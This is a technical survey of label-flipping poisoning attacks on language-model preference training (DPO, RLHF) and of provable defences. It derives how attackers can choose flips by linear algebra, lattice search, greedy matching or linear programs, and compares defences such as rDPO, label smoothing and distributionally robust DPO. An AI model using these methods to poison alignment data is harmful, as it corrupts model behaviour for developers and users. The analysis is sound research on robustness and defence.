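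The fading curvature becomes a problem when the data are separable, meaning that some direction a satisfies a·v > 0 for every comparison. For example, suppose one feature measures length and annotators always prefer the longer response. Increasing the weight on length then improves the fit to every label. The loss keeps falling towards zero without reaching it, so no finite θ minimises it.

In the unrestricted case, a single label is enough to push the implicit reward gap for its pair towards infinity. Shared features can prevent this, because a label on one prompt may oppose a label on another, but they no longer do so when there are many features and few comparisons. If the feature differences are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), some direction v satisfies a·v = 1 for every comparison, so the data are separable whatever labels an attacker flips. Yang, Xu and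 Lai used 50 comparisons and 768 features in one test, where one would expect independence. With data like these, the solution depends on an added penalty or on when training stops.

Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² increases the loss's curvature by λ in every direction, including directions that no comparison covers. This makes the loss strongly convex, meaning its curvature is at least some positive number m everywhere, with m ≥ λ.

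Suppose that ten annotators compare the same two responses and all choose the first. Each response has a single feature, 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second, so v = 1. The reference policy has θ_ref = 0, and β = 1. Without a penalty, the best θ is infinite. With λ = 0.1 and a loss summed over the ten comparisons, the best θ is 3.36. If only these two responses are available, the policy gives the first one a probability of 96.6%.

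The penalty's strength depends on β as well as λ. In terms of the fitted reward parameter u, it equals (λ/(2β²))‖u‖², so at β = 0.1 it is a hundred times stronger than a penalty of (λ/2)‖u‖² on a reward model. Nika and colleagues (2025) use λ for both the DPO and reward-model penalties, but equal values of λ regularise the two methods equally only when β = 1.

The alternative is to assume that training keeps θ within a distance R of the reference policy's parameter θ_ref, as Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) do in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Since ‖v‖ is at most 2, no logit can then exceed 2βR in absolute value, so the curvature factor has a positive minimum. Yang, Xu and Lai also require the feature differences to cover every direction in which training moves θ.

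This assumption avoids the bias of a penalty, which pulls the policy towards the reference even when all the labels are correct, but the curvature it guarantees can be tiny. With β = 1, the minimum factor is 0.105 for R = 1 and 0.000045 for R = 5. The assumption also doesn't guarantee that the loss has a finite minimiser, since it only restricts how far training goes.

Without a positive lower bound on curvature, even a small constant error in the gradient can move training further off course at every step. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a function that is zero everywhere. Gradient descent with the exact gradient never moves, but with a constant error added it moves the same distance at every step, so the gap between the two grows in proportion to the number of steps. The example shows that convexity alone cannot guarantee stability, but it does not show that DPO would behave this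 badly, because the function is not a DPO loss.

### The flip identity

Yang, Xu and Lai proved that flipping one label in log-linear DPO adds exactly βv to the gradient of that comparison's loss, whatever the value of θ. Here v is the feature difference before the flip.

Flipping the label swaps y_w and y_l, which changes v to −v, b to −b and z to −z. The gradient was β(σ(z) − 1)v. After the flip it is

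β(σ(−z) − 1)(−v) = βσ(z)v,

because 1 − σ(−z) = σ(z). Subtracting the old gradient from the new one gives

βσ(z)v − β(σ(z) − 1)v = βv.

The parameter θ affects both gradients through z, but it has no effect on their difference. Take v = (0.6, −0.2), β = 1 and b = 0:

| θ | z | Gradient, original label | Gradient, flipped label | Difference | σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), either label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
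| (0, 0) | 0 | (−0.300, 0.100) | (0.300, −0.100) | (0.6, −0.2) | 0.250 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | (−0.161, 0.054) | (0.439, −0.146) | (0.6, −0.2) | 0.197 |
| (−5, 0) | −3 | (−0.572, 0.191) | (0.028, −0.009) | (0.6, −0.2) | 0.045 |

The total change from flipping a label is the same at any gap, even though DPO gives a flipped label a heavy weight when the policy strongly disagrees with it (0.95 at a gap of 3, against 0.05 for the correct label). Flipping the label removes a push along v and adds one in the opposite direction, and the weights of these two pushes always sum to 1.

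The losses themselves lead to the same result. The flipped loss minus the original loss is

−log σ(−z) + log σ(z) = log( σ(z)/σ(−z) ) = z = β(θ·v − b).

For a log-linear policy, this difference is linear in θ, so its gradient is the constant βv and its second derivative is zero. Flipping labels therefore adds a constant vector to the gradient of the loss and leaves the curvature unchanged at every point. The Hessian stays the same because neither σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) nor vvᵀ changes when z and v change sign. In a neural network, z is not generally linear in the parameters, so the change in gradient usually varies during training.

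The argument also works for IPO's squared loss, (h − 1/(2β))², where h = θ·v − b for a log-linear policy. A flip changes h to −h and adds 2h/β to the loss, so the gradient shifts by the constant (2/β)v. Lowering β increases this shift but decreases DPO's. The two losses also have different curvatures, so the shifts alone are not enough to determine which method a flip harms more.

The flip dictionary is the collection of gradient shifts βv₁, …, βv_N, one for each of the N comparisons in a dataset. These shifts are exact for the training loss in Yang, Xu and Lai's attack paper, which is a sum over comparisons. The defence paper by Yang and colleagues uses the average loss instead, so each flip shifts the total gradient by βv/N. The attack paper also includes β and the sign of the label in vᵢ, while the defence paper uses vᵢ for the plain feature difference.

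### From the gradient to the trained policy

Label flips that shift the gradient by the same amount can move the trained parameters by different amounts. In the ten-annotator example with λ = 0.1, each flip adds exactly 1 to the gradient, but the second flip moves the solution about half as far as the first.

| Flipped labels | Best θ without a penalty | Best θ with λ = 0.1 | Probability of the first response, with λ = 0.1 |
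|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | infinite | 3.36 | 96.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.20 | 1.99 | 88.0% |
| 2 of 10 | 1.39 | 1.31 | 78.7% |

The first flip has a larger effect because the curvature is low at θ = 3.36, where the policy already agrees strongly with all ten labels. As θ falls, the curvature rises, so the same gradient shift moves θ less. Without a penalty, the first flip shifts the gradient by 1 and moves the best θ from infinity to 2.20.

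A common approximation estimates how far a flip moves θ by dividing the gradient shift by the curvature at the original solution. That curvature is 0.424, which gives an estimate of 2.36 for the first flip. θ actually moves by 1.37, because the curvature rises along the way. An attacker using this approximation would overestimate the flip's effect here, even though the gradient shift is exact.

Strong convexity limits how far one flip can move the solution. The clean gradient is zero at the original solution, so the gradient there after the flip is βv. Yang, Xu and Lai prove that if the gradient of an m-strongly convex function has length ε at some point, the minimiser lies within ε/m of that point. One flip therefore moves the solution by at most β‖v‖/λ, which is at most 2β/λ for any comparison the class allows. In the example this limit is 10, about seven times the actual movement.

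The change in the policy is limited too. Yang and colleagues show that the KL divergence between two log-linear policies whose parameters are a distance δ apart is at most δ²/2 on any prompt. For the first flip this limit is 0.93, but the KL divergence of the original solution from the new one is about 0.05. These limits hold for every dataset that satisfies the assumptions, so they are useful as guarantees but poor as predictions.

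How much damage a flip can do therefore depends on the rest of the data as well as the length of v. If two responses have identical features, v is zero and flipping their label changes nothing. Otherwise, a flip has less effect in a direction where many comparisons still provide curvature than in one that few comparisons cover.

### What attackers and defenders can compute before training

Because the shifts do not depend on θ, they also do not depend on which other labels the attacker flips. If the attacker flips a set F of labels, the gradient of the summed loss becomes

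∇L_attacked(θ) = ∇L_clean(θ) + Σ_{i in F} βvᵢ.

The attacker can check whether these flips would make training end at a chosen parameter θ† without training a model on the altered data. The attacker adds up the shifts and sees whether they cancel the clean gradient at θ†. If they do, θ† is the solution of the penalised problem, because a strongly convex loss has only one point with zero gradient. Choosing the flips is still hard, since even 50 comparisons allow about 10¹⁵ sets of flips.

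The attacker can build the flip dictionary without knowing the reference policy, because b does not appear in βv. An error in β would scale every shift by the same factor, so their ranking by size would not change. The attacker needs the reference policy and λ only to compute the clean gradient at θ†.

A defender can also use ‖v‖ without knowing which labels are wrong, because flipping a label reverses v but does not change its length. Yang and colleagues score each comparison by β‖v‖, the size of the gradient change that flipping its label would cause. For a dataset of 160,000 comparisons with 384 features each, computing the squared lengths takes about 61 million multiplications, a small amount of computation compared with training a language model.

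The defender cannot tell from the score whether a label is correct. A comparison with a high score may be correctly labelled and especially informative because its responses differ so much. Trimming removes the comparisons with the highest scores, so it limits what an attacker could do but also discards some clean data.

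## Theory of attacks: how many labels must be flipped to reach a chosen policy

Because each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, an attacker can write a targeted attack as a system of linear equations. Let V be the flip dictionary written as a matrix, with βvᵢ as its i-th column, and let x be a list of N zeros and ones, with a 1 for every label the attacker flips. If g† is the gradient of the clean penalised loss at the target parameter θ†, training on the altered labels ends at θ† exactly when

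Vx = −g†.

Yang and colleagues look for the solution with the fewest ones and call this a binary sparse approximation problem. The dataset and β determine V, and the target and the training settings then determine g†, so the attacker can choose only x.

### How close the attacker has to get

N labels allow at most 2^N values of Vx, while −g† can lie anywhere in a d-dimensional space, so an exact solution usually doesn't exist. The attacker can settle for

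‖Vx + g†‖ ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is the residual, the length of the gradient at θ† after the flips. If the loss has curvature of at least m everywhere, the gradient's length is at least m times the distance from the minimum, so the trained parameter lies within ε/m of θ†.

The attacker ultimately cares about the policy rather than the parameter. Using a lemma from Nika and colleagues, Yang and colleagues show that the total difference in response probabilities stays below τ if ε is at most mτ/(2√d). With 768 features, m = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, this requires a residual below 0.00018, although a single flip can shift the gradient by as much as 2β. This condition is stricter than necessary, and a residual of mτ, or 0.01 in this example, is small enough. Yang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most δ²/2 when the parameters are δ apart, and Pinsker's inequality then limits the total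 difference in probabilities to δ.

An attacker cannot reach some targets by flipping labels, however many are flipped. In a direction orthogonal to every feature difference in the dataset, only the penalty acts on θ, and it pulls θ back to θ_ref, so no set of flips can produce a target that differs from θ_ref in that direction. An attacker who can write new comparisons can reach such targets by choosing comparisons whose feature differences have a component in that direction.

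### A case with one feature

Suppose that 100 annotators compare the same two responses, and 80 prefer A while 20 prefer B. Each response has a single feature, 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so v is 1 for a label favouring A and −1 for a label favouring B. Let β = 1 and θ_ref = 0, and leave out the penalty. The gradient of the clean loss is then

100σ(θ) − 80.

The gradient is zero when σ(θ) = 0.8, so the clean policy gives A a probability of 80% if there are only two responses. The attacker wants the policy to be indifferent, which means θ† = 0. The gradient at that point is g† = 50 − 80 = −30. Flipping a label that favours A adds 1 to the gradient, so the attacker needs 30 flips, which leave 50 labels on each side.

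If an attacker stops after 29 flips, a residual of 1 remains and training ends at θ = 0.04, where A has a probability of 51%. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, the bound ε/m allows an error of up to 10, because only the penalty's curvature is guaranteed at every θ. The actual error is about 250 times smaller because the curvature near θ = 0 is about 25.

Yang and colleagues also prove a general lower bound on the number of flips:

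number of flips ≥ (‖g†‖ − ε)/(2β).

The proof uses only the triangle inequality and the fact that a feature difference has length at most 2. In the example the bound is 15, half the true number, because the feature difference has length 1 rather than 2. If the features were 1 and −1, the same labels would give g† = −60 and a bound of 30. The attacker would still need the same labels, so the gap between 15 and 30 comes from the scale of the features. Replacing 2β with the length of the longest column of V closes the gap in this example.

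### Whether a smaller β protects the policy

Yang and colleagues remark that a smaller β weakens each flip, so an attacker may need more flips to cancel a fixed g†. But g† itself contains β. In the example with a general β, the gradient at θ† = 0 is −30β and each flip adds β, so the attacker needs 30 flips for every value of β. The lower bound also stays at 15.

For other targets, the number of flips without a penalty is 80 − 100σ(βθ†). This formula gives the following values before rounding to whole labels:

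| Target probability of A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20.0 | 29.0 | 29.9 |
| 50% | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 33.5 | 30.3 |

Lowering β means the attacker needs more flips to reach the 60% target but far fewer to reach the 20% target. Training converges when σ of the implicit reward gap equals the share of labels favouring A. With a small β, any moderate target policy has an implicit reward gap close to zero, so the attacker only has to bring the labels close to an even split, even though a small β also moves the clean policy further from the target. At β = 0.1, the clean policy favours A by about a million to one, yet 33 or 34 flips are enough to bring A down to about 20%.

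The penalty complicates this because it is the only part of g† that doesn't shrink with β. With λ = 0.1, the 20% target takes 60.1 flips at β = 1, 34.8 at β = 0.1 and 44.2 at β = 0.01. The remark is therefore right when the penalty dominates the gradient at the target, but lowering β doesn't generally make a label-flipping attack harder.

### Why the general problem is hard

Yang and colleagues state without proof that deciding whether any set of flips succeeds is NP-hard. This holds even with a single feature, because each flip then shifts the gradient by a number, and the attacker must pick numbers from a list that add up to a given total. That choice is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. Any total can arise, because with a penalty the gradient takes every value as θ† varies.

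NP-hardness means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in time polynomial in the number of labels. It concerns the worst case, so particular cases can be easy. In the 100-annotator example, all the shifts have the same size, so the attacker only has to count.

The exact problem is also easy when the feature differences are linearly independent, as they probably are in Yang and colleagues' test with 50 comparisons. Vx = −g† then has at most one solution, even if the entries of x can be any real numbers, and linear algebra finds it. The exact problem can be hard only when the feature differences are linearly dependent, as they must be once there are more comparisons than features.

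### Searching with a lattice

Yang and colleagues propose two search methods. One first assumes that the attacker can flip each label any whole number of times, including a negative number. The sums Vz, where z is a list of whole numbers, then form a lattice, or regular grid, and the attacker wants the grid point nearest to −g†. Finding that point is the closest-vector problem, for which good approximate algorithms exist.

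The nearest grid point may not be a valid attack, since it might use one label three times and another minus once. Distance alone also takes no account of the number of flips. To deal with both problems, the method adds N coordinates to every column of V. In column i, the i-th new coordinate is a constant M and the others are zero. The target gets N zeros. The squared distance to the target becomes

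‖Vz + g†‖² + M²‖z‖².

When z contains only zeros and ones, ‖z‖² is the number of flips, so M² acts as a penalty per flip. The search first uses Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász reduction to describe the same grid with shorter and more nearly perpendicular steps. Babai's nearest-plane algorithm then rounds the target to a grid point one coordinate at a time. Finally, the method sets negative coefficients to 0 and coefficients above 1 to 1.

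The theory requires M to be large for one purpose and small for another. Suppose that an exact attack exists, that the smallest one has K* flips, and that no column of V is longer than B. Yang and colleagues prove that the best grid point has no coefficient beyond ±1 if M is at least

M₀ = B(√K* + √(K* + 3))/3.

Once M is large enough, the best point has no coefficient of 2 or more, because reducing such a coefficient by one lowers the penalty by at least 3M², which outweighs any increase in the residual term. If negative coefficients are also forbidden, every coefficient of the best point is 0 or 1.

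A large M can make it worthwhile to stop short of the target, however. To rule that out, Yang and colleagues assume separation. Let ρ_k be the smallest residual achievable with exactly k flips. Separation requires

ρ_k² > M²(K* − k) for every k below K*.

Stopping before the attack is exact must therefore add more to the residual term than it saves in flips. When this condition holds, the binary vector that minimises the combined objective is an exact attack with K* flips.

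Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions on M can conflict, and for exact attacks they always do. Removing one flip from the best attack leaves a residual no longer than B, so separation at k = K* − 1 requires M to be smaller than B. But M₀ equals B when K* = 1 and is larger than B for every other K*.

In the 100-annotator example, B = 1 and K* = 30, so separation requires M below 1, while M₀ is 3.74. With M = 3.74, the best list of zeros and ones has only 23 flips and leaves A with 57 of the 100 labels. With M below 1, the separation theorem applies to lists of zeros and ones, but the search covers all integers, so it can give a label favouring B a coefficient of −1. This matches no real flip, yet it shifts the sum by +1, just as flipping a label favouring A does. A grid point with 24 real flips and six of these −1 coefficients has a residual of zero, but the final step keeps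 only the 24 real flips.

The search may also miss the best grid point. With the usual settings, Babai's algorithm guarantees only that the distance is within a factor of √N·2^(N/2) of the minimum, and this factor is about 240 million for 50 comparisons. No theorem therefore covers the whole procedure, and the evidence for it is experimental. The computation needed for the reduction step also grows quickly with N, so Yang and colleagues use the lattice method only on small sets of comparisons.

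### Greedy matching

The other method suits an attacker with a budget of K flips. It tracks the vector r that the remaining flips must supply, initially −g†. At each step it calculates |βvᵢ·r|/‖βvᵢ‖ for every unused comparison, picks the one with the highest value, and subtracts that comparison's shift from r. It stops when the length of r is at most ε or the budget runs out. Yang and colleagues adapted it from binary matching pursuit, a signal-processing algorithm for finding which few components make up a signal.

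A greedy method never takes back a choice, so it works reliably only if the wrong flips look clearly worse than the right ones. The coherence μ of V measures how easily the method can confuse the two. It is the largest absolute cosine of the angle between any two columns of V, which is 0 if all the columns are perpendicular to each other and 1 if two of them lie along the same line.

Let b and B be the lengths of the shortest and longest columns. Suppose that some set of K* flips leaves a residual of at most ε. Yang and colleagues prove that the method picks a member of that set at every step if

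(2K* − 1)·μ·B < b − 2ε.

Ignoring the residual, at any step a correct flip that the method has not yet chosen scores at least b − (K* − 1)μB, and a wrong flip scores at most K*μB. The condition ensures that the first bound exceeds the second by at least 2ε, which is enough to allow for the residual.

To cover ten flips when the columns have equal length, the theorem requires every pair of shifts to be at least 87 degrees apart. The Welch bound implies that 20,000 vectors in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.035, so even for a perfectly arranged dataset of that size, the theorem covers at most 14 flips, or 0.07% of the labels. Real text features are much less spread out. Yang and colleagues measured a coherence of 0.81 in a random set of 401 comparisons, for which the theorem covers one flip.

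In the 100-annotator example the coherence is 1, so there is no guarantee. The score doesn't depend on the sign of βvᵢ·r, so all 100 comparisons tie at the first step, including the 20 whose flips would push the policy further towards A. The method may still work without the guarantee, but experiments are then the only evidence of how well it works.

### Proving that K flips are not enough

Yang and colleagues give two tests that can rule out every attack with K flips, whichever search method the attacker uses. Both compare the shift the attacker needs, which has length at least ‖g†‖ − ε, with the longest shift that K flips could produce. No K-flip attack exists if either

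‖g†‖ − ε > √K·‖V‖₂, or

(‖g†‖ − ε)² > B²(K + μK(K − 1)).

The spectral norm ‖V‖₂ is the largest factor by which V can stretch a vector. The spectral test follows because a 0–1 vector with at most K ones has Euclidean length at most √K. The coherence test follows from expanding the squared length of a sum of K shifts. Each shift contributes at most B², and each ordered pair of different shifts contributes at most μB².

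In the 100-annotator example, ‖V‖₂ = 10, so the spectral test rules out attacks with up to 8 flips. The coherence test rules out attacks with up to 29, and the true minimum is 30. The coherence test is exact here because all the useful shifts point the same way, so their lengths add up. If the shifts were perpendicular and of length 1, the attacker would need at least 900 of them to cancel a gradient of length 30. Low coherence therefore increases the number of flips a target requires, although it also helps a greedy attacker recognise the right ones.

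The spectral test can rule out more flips than the coherence test when a dataset contains duplicates. Suppose a dataset has 100 perpendicular shifts of length 1 plus a copy of one of them, and the target gradient has length 10. The copy alone raises the coherence to 1, so the coherence test rules out up to 9 flips. The spectral norm rises only from 1 to √2, so the spectral test rules out up to 49.

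The tests establish that the gradient at θ† can't be small, but a defender needs to know that training can't end near θ†. The curvature of the summed loss never exceeds Nβ² + λ, so if training ended within δ of θ†, the gradient at θ† would be at most (Nβ² + λ)δ. Setting ε to that value lets the tests rule out the whole neighbourhood. In the example, the curvature is never above 25, so δ = 0.1 corresponds to ε = 2.5, and the coherence test then shows that 27 or fewer flips can't bring training that close to θ†. This bound is again exact, because 27 flips leave θ at 0.12 and 28 bring it to 0.08.

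The other difficulty is that g† depends on the clean labels, so only someone with trusted labels can compute it. A defender can still compute B, μ and ‖V‖₂ from an attacked dataset, because flips only change the signs of columns. Each test also covers only one target, and a defender rarely knows which policy an attacker is aiming for.

### Flipping labels at minimum cost

If the attacker can flip a fraction of a label, the search becomes much easier. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, study an annotator who sees the whole labelled dataset and can change labels but not prompts or responses. In their setup, the developer trains a reward model that is linear in fixed features, then adopts the optimal policy for that reward. Since DPO has the same optimal policy, they apply their results to DPO as well.

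For each comparison, with the two responses in a fixed order, qᵢ is the probability that the label favours the first. An attacker can change qᵢ to any value between 0 and 1, and the developer then minimises the expected loss under the resulting probabilities. A fractional qᵢ can represent the share of votes when many annotators judge the same pair. The size of the attack is the total change, Σ|qᵢ − q_Oᵢ|, where q_O holds the original probabilities, though the theorems also cover other norms.

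The central result follows from the gradient of the reward-model loss. For reward weights w and feature differences vᵢ, the gradient is

Σᵢ (σ(w·vᵢ) − qᵢ)·vᵢ.

The labels enter only through the sum of qᵢvᵢ. If Φ is the matrix with columns vᵢ, any two sets of labels with the same Φq produce the same reward. Let q_A be a set of label probabilities that leads to the attacker's target reward. The cheapest way to reach that reward is then to find the change ζ that solves

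minimise ‖ζ‖ subject to Φζ = Φ(q_A − q_O) and 0 ≤ q_O + ζ ≤ 1.

This is a convex problem with linear constraints. With the objective above, it is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The proof assumes that the feature differences in the dataset cover every direction in which two responses to the same prompt could differ. The data then determine the reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

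In the 100-annotator example, a reward that scores A and B equally predicts a probability of 0.5 for every label. Moving all 100 labels to 0.5 requires a total change of 50, because each label changes by one half. But 20 of those labels move from B towards A, which cancels some of the movement in the other direction. The linear program leaves those 20 unchanged and reaches the same reward with a total change of 30.

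### Bounds on the cost

Kusaka and colleagues also bound the minimum cost without solving the program. Let a = q_A − q_O be the direct change, and let P be the projection onto the row space of Φ. Pa is the part of the change that affects the reward, and the rest of a has no effect. For the total-change cost, the lower bound is

‖Pa‖₂² / (largest absolute entry of Pa).

In the example, P replaces every entry of a with the average, −0.3, so the bound is 100·0.09/0.3 = 30, which is the true minimum. The bound can be used like Yang and colleagues' tests, because an attacker who controls k labels can't reach any reward for which the bound exceeds k. It also applies to whole flips, which are a special case of fractional ones.

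The upper bound starts from Pa, which often requires fewer label flips than a but may push some probabilities below 0 or above 1. Kusaka and colleagues mix Pa with the smallest proportion of a that they can show will bring every probability back into range. In the example, the upper bound is again 30. The bound is much less informative when q_A consists of zeros and ones, as happens when q_A comes from an existing attack with one label per comparison. If Pa then pushes any probability out of range, the mixture is just a, and the upper bound is the number of labels the original attack flips.

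The saving depends on how much the projection removes from a. P has rank at most d, the number of features, so a dataset with many more comparisons than features offers many ways to produce the same reward. If the feature differences are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as comparisons, P removes nothing and the direct change is the only solution. Kusaka and colleagues prove more generally that the minimum cost of a given target reward never falls when a feature map is replaced with one that can express everything the old one could. They take this to suggest that models with more features are more robust to label flips, but the theorem supports that only for a fixed target and fixed features.

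When training also changes the features, many combinations of features and weights can minimise the loss, and the attacker can't be sure which one training will find. Kusaka and colleagues therefore require only that the target reward be one of the minimisers for an attack to succeed. In the worst case for the developer, the d equations in Φζ = Φa reduce to one, in which each label's weight is its reward gap under the target. The number of label flips needed to satisfy this equation is a lower bound on the number needed for any learned features. Kusaka and colleagues consider this bound too pessimistic as a forecast, since suitable features may not exist and training may find a different minimiser.

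The program can also reduce how much an existing attack has to change the labels. Kusaka and colleagues take the labels that the attack would produce as q_A, solve for the probabilities that give exactly the same reward with the least change to the original labels, and round them to values that the dataset can contain. With m annotations per comparison these values are multiples of 1/m, so with one annotation every label becomes 0 or 1. Rounding can change the reward, and no theorem limits by how much.

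### Whole flips and fractional flips

The two analyses use the same equation. Suppose the originally preferred response comes first in each comparison, so that every entry of q_O is 1, and x is the amount by which each label moves. Without a penalty, dividing Vx = −g† by β gives Φx = Φ(1 − q_A), which is Kusaka and colleagues' constraint. The analyses differ in what the attacker can do and what counts as success.

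| | Yang and colleagues | Kusaka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change to a label | Flipped or not | Any fraction |
| Training loss | Recorded labels, with a penalty on θ | Expected labels, without a penalty |
| Constraint | Policy near the target, through the gradient at θ† | Reward whose optimal policy is the target |
| Cost | Number of flips, sometimes with a budget K | Total change in label probabilities, or another norm |
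| Finding the minimum | NP-hard in general | Convex; a linear program for total change |

Constraining the reward is equivalent to constraining the policy if the developer solves the second stage exactly. For log-linear DPO with a reference policy in the same class, the reward weights are β(θ − θ_ref), so each reward corresponds to one value of θ. If the reinforcement-learning stage of reward-model RLHF falls short of the optimum, however, Kusaka and colleagues' attacker gets the intended reward but may not get the intended policy. Their attacker can also target a reward without knowing the reference policy, whereas Yang and colleagues' attacker needs the reference policy to compute g†.

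Allowing fractional flips is a mild idealisation. When the original labels are all 0 or 1, the linear program always has an optimal solution with at most d fractional entries, because there are only d equations. With 160,000 comparisons and 384 features, at least 99.7% of the labels in that solution would be whole. Rounding the rest changes the gradient by at most dβ. If the comparisons keep covering every direction as N grows, the curvature of the summed loss grows with N, so the error in θ shrinks roughly in proportion to d/N.

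NP-hardness therefore gives a developer little protection when comparisons far outnumber features. Finding the exact minimum number of whole flips may be infeasible, but the attacker can get close to the target by solving a linear program and rounding the result. Language models have wide feature vectors, which make the protection greater. Kusaka and colleagues' largest dataset has 160,800 comparisons, and one of their models has 4,096 features. With these sizes, up to 2.5% of the labels could be fractional in the program's solution, half the 5% that the original attack in their experiments flips.

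## Theory of defences: guarantees when some labels are wrong

Every defence has to assume something about the wrong labels, because the same corrupted dataset may have come from several different clean ones. Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B, and an attacker can flip 10 labels. If the recorded labels split evenly, the clean labels may have favoured A by 60 to 40, or B by 60 to 40. A training method receives the same dataset in both cases, so it produces the same policy. The probability this policy gives A must differ from the clean policy's by at least 10 percentage points in one of the two cases. Collecting more labels does not reduce this minimum error if the attacker can still flip 10% of them.

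### Random errors at a known rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label is wrong with the same known probability ε, which is below one half and does not depend on the comparison. Let z be the implicit reward gap under the correct label and ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) the DPO loss. An error changes z to −z. They look for a corrected loss L whose average over the errors equals the clean loss, so it must satisfy

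(1 − ε)·L(z) + ε·L(−z) = ℓ(z)

(1 − ε)·L(−z) + ε·L(z) = ℓ(−z).

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, gives

L(z) = [ (1 − ε)·ℓ(z) − ε·ℓ(−z) ] / (1 − 2ε).

The first equation is the statement that L is unbiased. Chowdhury and colleagues call training with this loss robust DPO, or rDPO.

The flip identity, ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, reduces the corrected loss to ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε). For a log-linear policy, the correction subtracts εβv/(1 − 2ε) from each comparison's gradient, where v is the feature difference as recorded. On average, random errors add ε·Σβvᵢ to the summed gradient, where vᵢ is the correctly labelled difference, and the correction subtracts the same amount.

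Label smoothing, also called conservative DPO, uses the loss (1 − ε)·ℓ(z) + ε·ℓ(−z), which equals ℓ(z) + εz. The εz term has the opposite sign to the extra term in rDPO, so label smoothing reduces the gradient weight of every comparison, while rDPO increases it. With ε = 0.1, the weight of a comparison at the start of training is 0.5 under DPO, 0.625 under rDPO and 0.4 under label smoothing.

The table gives the probability of A at the minimum of each loss for the earlier example, in which 80 of 100 annotators prefer A. The calculation uses one feature and no penalty, and sets ε to the true share of wrong labels.

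| Corruption | Recorded labels, A to B | DPO | Label smoothing | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% random errors, on average | 74 to 26 | 74% | 69% | 80% |
| 10 chosen flips against A | 70 to 30 | 70% | 66% | 75% |
| 30 chosen flips against A | 50 to 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 chosen flips against A | 40 to 60 | 40% | 48% | 0% |

When label errors are random, rDPO recovers the clean policy. This guarantee fails when an attacker chooses the flips, because it relies on averaging over errors that are equally likely in every comparison. An attacker can make the flips add up in almost any direction the data allow, but rDPO can only subtract a multiple of the sum of the recorded shifts. When the labels split evenly, that sum is zero and the correction has no effect at any value of ε. After 40 flips, the sum points the wrong way, so the correction pushes the policy further in the attacker's direction.

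The correction also depends on using the right ε. If the developer assumes 20% errors when the true rate is 10%, rDPO gives A 90%. Chowdhury and colleagues assume ε is known in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice.

For log-linear policies, they prove that with high probability the estimate θ̂ differs from the optimal parameter θ* by

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ = O( √(d/n) / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) + B√λ ),

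where n is the number of comparisons, d the number of features, and B a limit on the length of θ. The norm on the left counts an error more heavily in directions the feature differences cover well. The constant λ belongs to the analysis, and can be zero if the data cover every direction. The error then vanishes as n grows, and noise only raises the price: matching DPO on clean labels takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, or 1.6 times at 10% errors and 25 times at 40%.

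The constant γ is again a minimum curvature factor. With β = 1 and features of length at most 1, γ is 0.018 for B = 1 and about two billionths for B = 5, so the bound can be uninformative for any realistic dataset.

The limit B is also needed in practice because, on a comparison with a single label, the term −εz/(1 − 2ε) makes the corrected loss fall without bound as the gap z grows. With ordinary DPO, the gradient shrinks toward zero as the gap grows. The label-smoothing loss reaches its minimum at a finite gap of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1. Label smoothing therefore restrains the overconfidence that comes from having one label per pair, even though it worsens the bias from random errors.

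A third loss, −log[(1 − ε)·σ(z) + ε·σ(−z)], is the exact negative log-likelihood of the recorded labels under Chowdhury and colleagues' noise model. They reject this loss too, because its average differs from the clean loss. With plentiful data, however, it has the same minimum as rDPO (80% in the first row of the table), so bias in the loss need not carry over to the policy. The loss is not convex, so training could stop at a poor solution.

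### Reweighting the comparisons

Distributionally robust optimisation trains the policy for the worst data distribution within some distance of the recorded one, and it does not require a known error rate. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) present two such methods in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. KLDPO measures the distance with the KL divergence, and WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far data points have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

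In KLDPO, the worst-case distribution gives comparison i a weight proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/τ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on that comparison and τ is a temperature, so the comparisons that the policy fits worst get the most weight. This formula has the same form as the one for the optimal policy, with comparisons in place of responses and losses in place of rewards.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, start from similar language and arrive at the opposite weights. Their method, Dr. DPO, minimises

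−β′ · log( average of exp(−ℓᵢ/β′) ),

which weights each comparison in proportion to exp(−ℓᵢ/β′). The number β′ is separate from DPO's β and has a default of 1. At that value the loss is simply the negative logarithm of the average probability that the policy assigns to the recorded labels, so one badly fitted label among N can cost the average at most 1/N.

Since exp(−ℓ) = σ(z), each comparison's contribution to the gradient is easy to compare. The values below omit β, the feature difference and the normalisation of the weights.

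| Implicit reward gap | DPO | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | KLDPO, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (policy agrees with the label) | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| −3 (policy disagrees) | 0.95 | 0.045 | 20 |

Dr. DPO's objective maximises the log-likelihood over nearby distributions, so it uses the most favourable one, although Wu and colleagues describe it as optimising against the worst case. In their illustration, two comparisons have log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0, and Dr. DPO with β′ = 0.1 gives nearly all the weight to the first. Optimising against the worst case would favour the second, which has the higher loss.

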